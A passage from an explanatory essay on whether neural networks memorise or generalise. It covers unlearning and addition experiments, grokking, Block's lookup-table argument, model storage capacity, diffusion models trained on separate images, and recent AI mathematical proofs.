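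For the remaining tokens, the team transplanted internal activity from the copy that had memorised the passages into the one that had not. This could make the second copy produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four. When a transplant at a given layer worked, it usually still worked if the second copy computed part of that layer with its own weights. The second copy had never learned the passage, so recitation must rely partly on general mechanisms. A few components near the input differed more between the copies and probably held more of the memorised information.

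Huang and colleagues also tested methods for making a model forget a passage. After two of these methods, a small model could still recite 22% of the passages in full from their original openings. With slightly longer, shorter or reworded openings, this rose to 56%. A fall in recitation therefore may not mean the memory has gone. When Merullo and colleagues applied a similar test to their own edit, the average length of correct recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

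In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied memorised answers that contradict a general rule. They trained a small transformer on four-digit addition, with wrong answers for 5% of the problems, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The network first learned to add. After about 4,000 steps, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the problems it had been given wrong answers for, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to switch to the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps.

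The network still calculated the right answers after memorising the wrong ones. The team applied the network's final output step to an earlier layer to see what it would have answered at that point. One layer before the end, it would have given the correct first digit for about half of these problems and the memorised digit for about a tenth. At the last layer, it gave the memorised digit almost every time.

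A second task tested whether the memorised answers depended on this calculation. The network learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Some questions had a wrong name as their answer. The network had to identify Drew to work out the right answer, but it could memorise a wrong answer without doing so. When the team removed the information about Drew from the network's activity, the probability of the memorised wrong answers fell substantially, though not as much as the probability of correct answers to new questions.

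Du and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on reasoning, but their result could have another explanation. The information about Drew also helps to identify the question, so a network that looked up the answer without reasoning might use "Drew" as part of the key. Removing that information would then harm the look-up. The addition results don't have this weakness, but they show only that the network still calculated the correct sum, not that the memorised answer depended on that calculation.

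Du and colleagues also found dissociations when they disabled attention heads in the addition network. Disabling a pair of heads that read the first digits of the two numbers harmed correct addition more than memorised answers. Disabling another pair, which read the second digits, did the reverse. These results don't meet Shallice's definition, because disabling either pair did similar damage to memorised answers. The team proposed a simpler explanation than separate systems, which is that the first digit of a sum depends mostly on the first digits of the numbers, whereas the network can use all the digits as cues to a memorised answer.

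The memorised answers were nevertheless easy to remove. In memorising 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the network had slightly changed the activity of neurons it also used for addition. One neuron's activity on this problem dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the team replaced neuron activity in the later layers with the activity from before memorisation, the memorised answers largely disappeared and accuracy on new problems returned to 100%. A memory can therefore be removed without harming a general ability that uses the same neurons, so the success of the curvature edit doesn't show that recitation relies on separate parts of the network.

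If memories depend on general computation but general computation doesn't depend on memories, researchers should find only half of a double dissociation. They could remove memories without destroying general abilities, but could not destroy general abilities without destroying memories too. Measuring recitation after deleting high-curvature components would help test this.

### A network that memorised first

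Du and colleagues' addition network generalised before it memorised. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that memorisation and generalisation emerge in language models at roughly the same time, early in training. Some small networks, however, memorise first. They answer every training example correctly but fail on new ones, and they start to generalise only after much more training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

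In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network does its task and used this to separate the contributions of memorisation and generalisation. The network added pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around to 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It soon fitted the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but took around 10,000 passes through the training data to generalise to the rest.

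The trained network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. To choose an answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$, it gives each candidate a score of roughly

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k\in\{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are weights for the five frequencies $k$. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. An answer that is wrong by eight still gets 0.998 from the first frequency, but with equal weights its total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

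Nanda and colleagues then removed the five frequencies from the network's output to see how well it could answer the training pairs without the general method. In a separate test, they kept only those frequencies to see how well the general method worked alone. They repeated both tests on checkpoints from throughout training.

| Passes through the data | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Effect of removing the five frequencies |
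|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Little harm on training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Increasing harm on training pairs |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Harm levels off |

The ordinary training and test losses hardly changed for 8,000 passes while the network moved from memorised answers to the general method. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network still did badly on new pairs because noise from the memorised solution drowned out the general one. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, then removed the memorised solution because the general method needed smaller weights.

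The separation here is closer to complete than in the studies of language models. Early in training, the network could answer the training pairs without the general method. At the end of training, keeping only the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the general method worked without what remained of the memorised solution. Removing the directions in the network's activity that carry those frequencies instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

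But the two solutions were not independent, because they used the same layers and competed for the same outputs. The separation in time also depended on how the network was trained. With enough training data, the network generalised with no delay. It did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint.

The team measured memorisation as the performance that remained after they removed the general method. This works if the memorised solution is spread across many frequencies, so that removing five of them barely affects it. They also needed to know the general method in full. They found the five frequencies by studying the finished network, then applied the measures to earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI systems work internally, describes working backwards from a finished network as typical, and grokking as the controlled setting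 where researchers have demonstrated this most completely. Nobody has a comparable description of how a large language model produces ordinary text, so researchers can't subtract its general abilities to see what it has memorised.

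## Can behaviour alone ever rule out stored examples?

The nearest-neighbour program of earlier sections stores examples and uses them to work out answers to new items. A more extreme program would store every answer in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined one that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

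Block imagines a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed during that hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

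If he is right, logic alone can't rule out stored answers, however well a machine does on a test of fixed length. The main replies therefore also rely on the empirical fact that storage is limited.

### Tables too large to exist

Block considers this objection himself. He supposes that 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense and that an hour's test contains about 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller machine would store a tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but on the same assumptions the judge's 50 sentences would still lead to 10⁷⁵⁰ different endings.

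*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) makes the argument with a simpler task. Someone who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and looks up the total in a book with an entry for every possible list. The book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. A book of 10²⁰ entries is roughly the most that anyone could build, and it would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

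Levesque then describes a second book, as short as a pamphlet, that contains the sums of all pairs of single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. He says that a person who follows this book really is adding, and so is a person who looks up the sums of pairs of ten-digit numbers and combines them. But he accepts that if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, someone could look up every answer without knowing how to add.

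This argument assumes that the machine would be right across the whole range of questions, but a tester can only try a few. Choosing the questions at random largely solves this problem. If a table covers a share $f$ of the possible questions, it will pass a test of $n$ random ones with probability $f^n$. A table that covers 99% of them would answer 100 random questions correctly 37% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't prove complete coverage. But a table that covers only one in 10¹⁸⁰ would almost certainly fail the first question.

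Levesque also assumes that any method other than looking up the whole answer would count as addition. This is the weaker assumption, and it is partly a decision about how to use the word "addition".

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a conversation a stored table could cover. If speech carries $\beta$ bits of information per second, there are about $2^{\beta t}$ possible conversations of $t$ seconds. A store of radius $r$ holds $\alpha r^3$ bits, where $\alpha$ depends on how densely it packs information. The longest test it can pass is therefore

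$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

Shieber estimates $\beta$ at 16.7 bits per second, from 200 words a minute and five bits per word. The highest density he considers is one bit per Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres.

| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The size of the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but signals must cross the store in time | About 27 seconds |
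| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Better technology would hardly raise the 27-second limit, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. Shieber writes in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that he assumes only the laws of physics. His conclusion depends little on his estimate of how much information speech carries. If speech carried only a tenth as much, the limit would rise to just under five minutes.

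Block answers such calculations by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, one conceivable counterexample refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it. He adds that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case storage would have no limit.

Shieber concludes that Block's objection to the Turing test fails, but the two mostly address different questions. Block asks what "intelligence" means, while Shieber asks what a machine in this universe could do. Physical limits are what matter for a neural network, because it is an existing machine whose weights researchers can count.

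Block's stronger objection here is that a machine doesn't need to converse perfectly to pass for a person, since people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. He suggests combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which turned users' own words into questions. Block admits that such tricks only delay the point when there are too many conversations to store, but they might delay it long enough for the machine to pass. Storage limits therefore rule out a complete table of conversations, but they don't rule out a program that stores some answers and adapts them.

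### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. Each string had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. For $N$ strings $x_i$, the amount memorised is

$$M = 704N - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 p(x_i)\big]$$

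where $p(x_i)$ is the probability the trained model gives to a string. The sum is the number of bits someone would need to write down all the strings with the model's help. A model that has learned nothing saves no bits, while one that has memorised every string saves nearly all of them.

In models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight as the number of strings grew. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

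If the same figure holds for a model with a billion weights, that model can store about 3.6 billion bits. The next table shows how much of that capacity a complete list of sums would use if the model stored each answer separately.

| Numbers added | Problems | Bits per answer | Size of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of up to 3 digits | 10⁶ | 11 | 0.3% of capacity |
| Two of up to 4 digits | 10⁸ | 15 | 42% of capacity |
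| Two of up to 5 digits | 10¹⁰ | 18 | 50 times capacity |
| Two of up to 10 digits | 10²⁰ | 35 | About a trillion times capacity |

A perfect score on three-digit addition is therefore compatible with a full table, and a perfect score on random ten-digit problems is not.

Showing that a table can't fit, however, requires an upper limit on storage. The figure from Morris and colleagues is a lower limit, because training may not find the best way to store the strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used random labels, reports only about 0.8 bits per weight and also states that its measurements are not upper limits. But a 32-bit weight can't hold more than 32 bits, so a billion of them hold at most 32 billion bits. The five-digit list needs 180 billion, so it still wouldn't fit. The argument gets weaker as models grow. At 3.6 bits per weight, the list would fill only 5% of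 the capacity of a model with a trillion weights.

The size of the training data is often a tighter limit. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if every token had been a different ten-digit addition problem, the training data would have contained fewer than one in six million of all such problems. A tester who chooses these problems at random can be almost certain that they are new, without searching the training data.

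A network can add with very little storage if it uses the right method. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a transformer with five adjustable numbers that an AI agent designed from the rules of the task. The transformer added two ten-digit numbers correctly in all 10,010 test problems. Five 32-bit numbers hold 160 bits, enough to store only four such answers. But the agent had built much of the method into the network's structure, including a component for carrying, and the five numbers don't include that structure. The example also doesn't show that a network would find such a method by training on sums.

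A program can also get every sum right by storing a few examples and filling in the rest. Suppose it stores only 0 + 0 = 0, 100 + 0 = 100, 0 + 100 = 100 and 100 + 100 = 200. It answers any other problem with an average of these four answers, giving more weight to closer problems. For 30 + 60, suitable weights are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18, and the average is

$$0.28\times 0 + 0.12\times 100 + 0.42\times 100 + 0.18\times 200 = 90$$

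This works for every pair of numbers from 0 to 100. If the program stores 9,999,999,999 in place of 100, with the matching sums, it works for all 10²⁰ ten-digit problems. Few tasks are this easy to interpolate. The models that Hu and colleagues tested were not interpolating this well, because they failed in the middle of a withheld square of additions. Still, we cannot tell from the number of possible questions whether a network compares new problems with stored ones, or combines stored fragments such as the 100 sums in Levesque's pamphlet.

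For ordinary text, capacity limits how much a model can memorise on average. A model with eight billion weights, storing 3.6 bits in each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, can store about 0.002 bits per token. But it can use far more of its capacity on some passages than on others, so it can reproduce parts of a famous novel while retaining almost nothing of a typical web page.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. With enough text, the models completed training passages almost exactly as often as unseen ones, so successful completions were no longer evidence of memorisation. The team think models start to generalise when their capacity is full, but Wang and colleagues dispute this.

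### Networks trained on separate images

If a network's answers depend on particular training examples, a second network trained on different examples should give different answers. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested this with networks that generate images. Such a network learns to remove noise. It receives $y = x + z$, where $x$ is a photograph and $z$ is random noise, and learns to output the average of all the photographs that could lie behind $y$, weighted by their probability:

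$$f(y) \approx \mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$$

To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

The team trained pairs of networks on photographs of celebrities' faces, with no photographs shared within a pair, and had both networks generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 training photographs each, the networks produced near-copies of their own training images. With 1,000, the results resembled a training image but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which didn't look like any photograph in either training set.

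Kadkhodaie and colleagues consider this stronger evidence of generalisation than similar average scores on training and test images. Two networks can have the same average error and still give different outputs, but here the outputs matched. The experiment comes close to a direct test of counterfactual dependence, because replacing every training photograph barely changed the outputs.

It also counts against one exemplar model. Suppose a program stores $n$ training images and removes noise by averaging them, giving more weight to those closer to the noisy image:

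$$f(y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. This is the best possible solution for the training images alone. As the noise decreases, the nearest stored image dominates, and the program ends up reproducing it. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes work that reached the same conclusion for a related kind of model, and inferred that these networks generalise because they fail to fit this solution. Two such programs with no images in common would not produce the same new face.

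Other uses of stored examples could still pass. A program might compare small patches instead of whole images, and two sets of 100,000 faces contain many nearly identical patches of skin and hair. In simpler tasks, even averaging would pass. Suppose two programs each store the ages and heights of 100,000 people, with no one in both sets, and predict a person's height by averaging the stored people of the same age. If each average covers about 1,000 people, the two predictions will typically differ by a few millimetres, even though both come entirely from stored examples.

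Agreement between networks doesn't guarantee that they are right, either. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as an output that hardly varies with the choice of training set, so two networks can meet the definition and still make the same errors. They found such errors with some artificial images for which they knew roughly the best output. The networks retained patterns that an ideal noise remover would have discarded, apparently because their design favoured those patterns.

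Later work has repeated the experiment and added some qualifications. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) used another type of image generator and again found that the outputs converged with 10,000 to 100,000 training images. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), two models trained on separate sets of only 2,048 faces produced nearly identical images early in training, until they began to memorise. Whether two networks agree therefore depends on how long they train as well as how many images they train on.

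*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation similar to the argument from capacity. It argues that a compact network can represent the function that best removes noise across the whole population of images, but that the function that memorises the training images needs a network whose size grows with the number of those images.

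A generator that doesn't copy its training images may still treat them differently from unseen ones. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that leading image generators reconstruct training images better than unseen ones, and that the difference increases with model size and training time. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* still calls it unresolved whether these models truly generalise. If generalising only means that the output doesn't depend on particular training images, the experiment with 100,000 faces shows fairly clearly that those networks generalise, but it doesn't show how they do it.

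Researchers can't run this test on existing large language models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) points out that most of them train on overlapping collections of web pages, books, computer code and Wikipedia, so they can't be completely independent. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares models that differ in the random numbers used in training. Their predictions seem to converge for frequent words and function words such as "the", but for other words they may end up further apart than before training. This comparison doesn't test whether predictions depend on particular texts, because that would require models trained on different texts.

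A proper test would split a collection of text in two, remove near-copies that occur in both halves, and train a separate model on each half. Agreement between the models would still be hard to interpret when both halves contain the same facts, because two models that have memorised different sentences about the capital of France will both answer "Paris".

### Answers that nobody had written down

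Block compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man plays brilliantly, but the moves are not his own. A model can't repeat someone else's answer if nobody had found that answer when the model was trained.

In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, unless P = NP, for many optimisation problems no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and that the results fell into 372 groups. The many failures matter for judging the model's reliability, but they don't make retrieval a better explanation of its successes.

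Researchers have to check that an answer is new before treating it as evidence of generalisation. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SoylentNews reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Specialists are much less likely to have overlooked a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because many have been looking for one.

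The conjecture's proof also contains a part that seems to be new. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, summarises a lecture on the proof by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. Earlier attempts got stuck using two known ways of encoding information, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code. The model discovered a code based on trees that avoids their limitations. The model therefore didn't retrieve the whole proof, and probably didn't retrieve this central component, but it may have adapted the code from other codes in its training data.

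More is known about the methods behind an earlier result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine describes the result as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the proof used tools that had been standard in algebraic number theory for decades, but mathematicians had thought it far-fetched to use them on this problem.

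The model used these tools in a less familiar way. The mathematician Will Sawin explains that the natural approach is to choose one number system and take larger and larger pieces of it, but this only reproduces Erdős's original bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems. Bloom attributes its success to superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

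Both proofs rule out retrieval of a complete answer, but neither shows how the model combined the parts. It might have reasoned from general principles, or recalled earlier cases in which number theory had helped with geometry and adapted the closest one, and mathematicians do both. Researchers would have to retrain the model without particular papers, and see whether it still found the construction, to learn whether the unit-distance proof depended on them.
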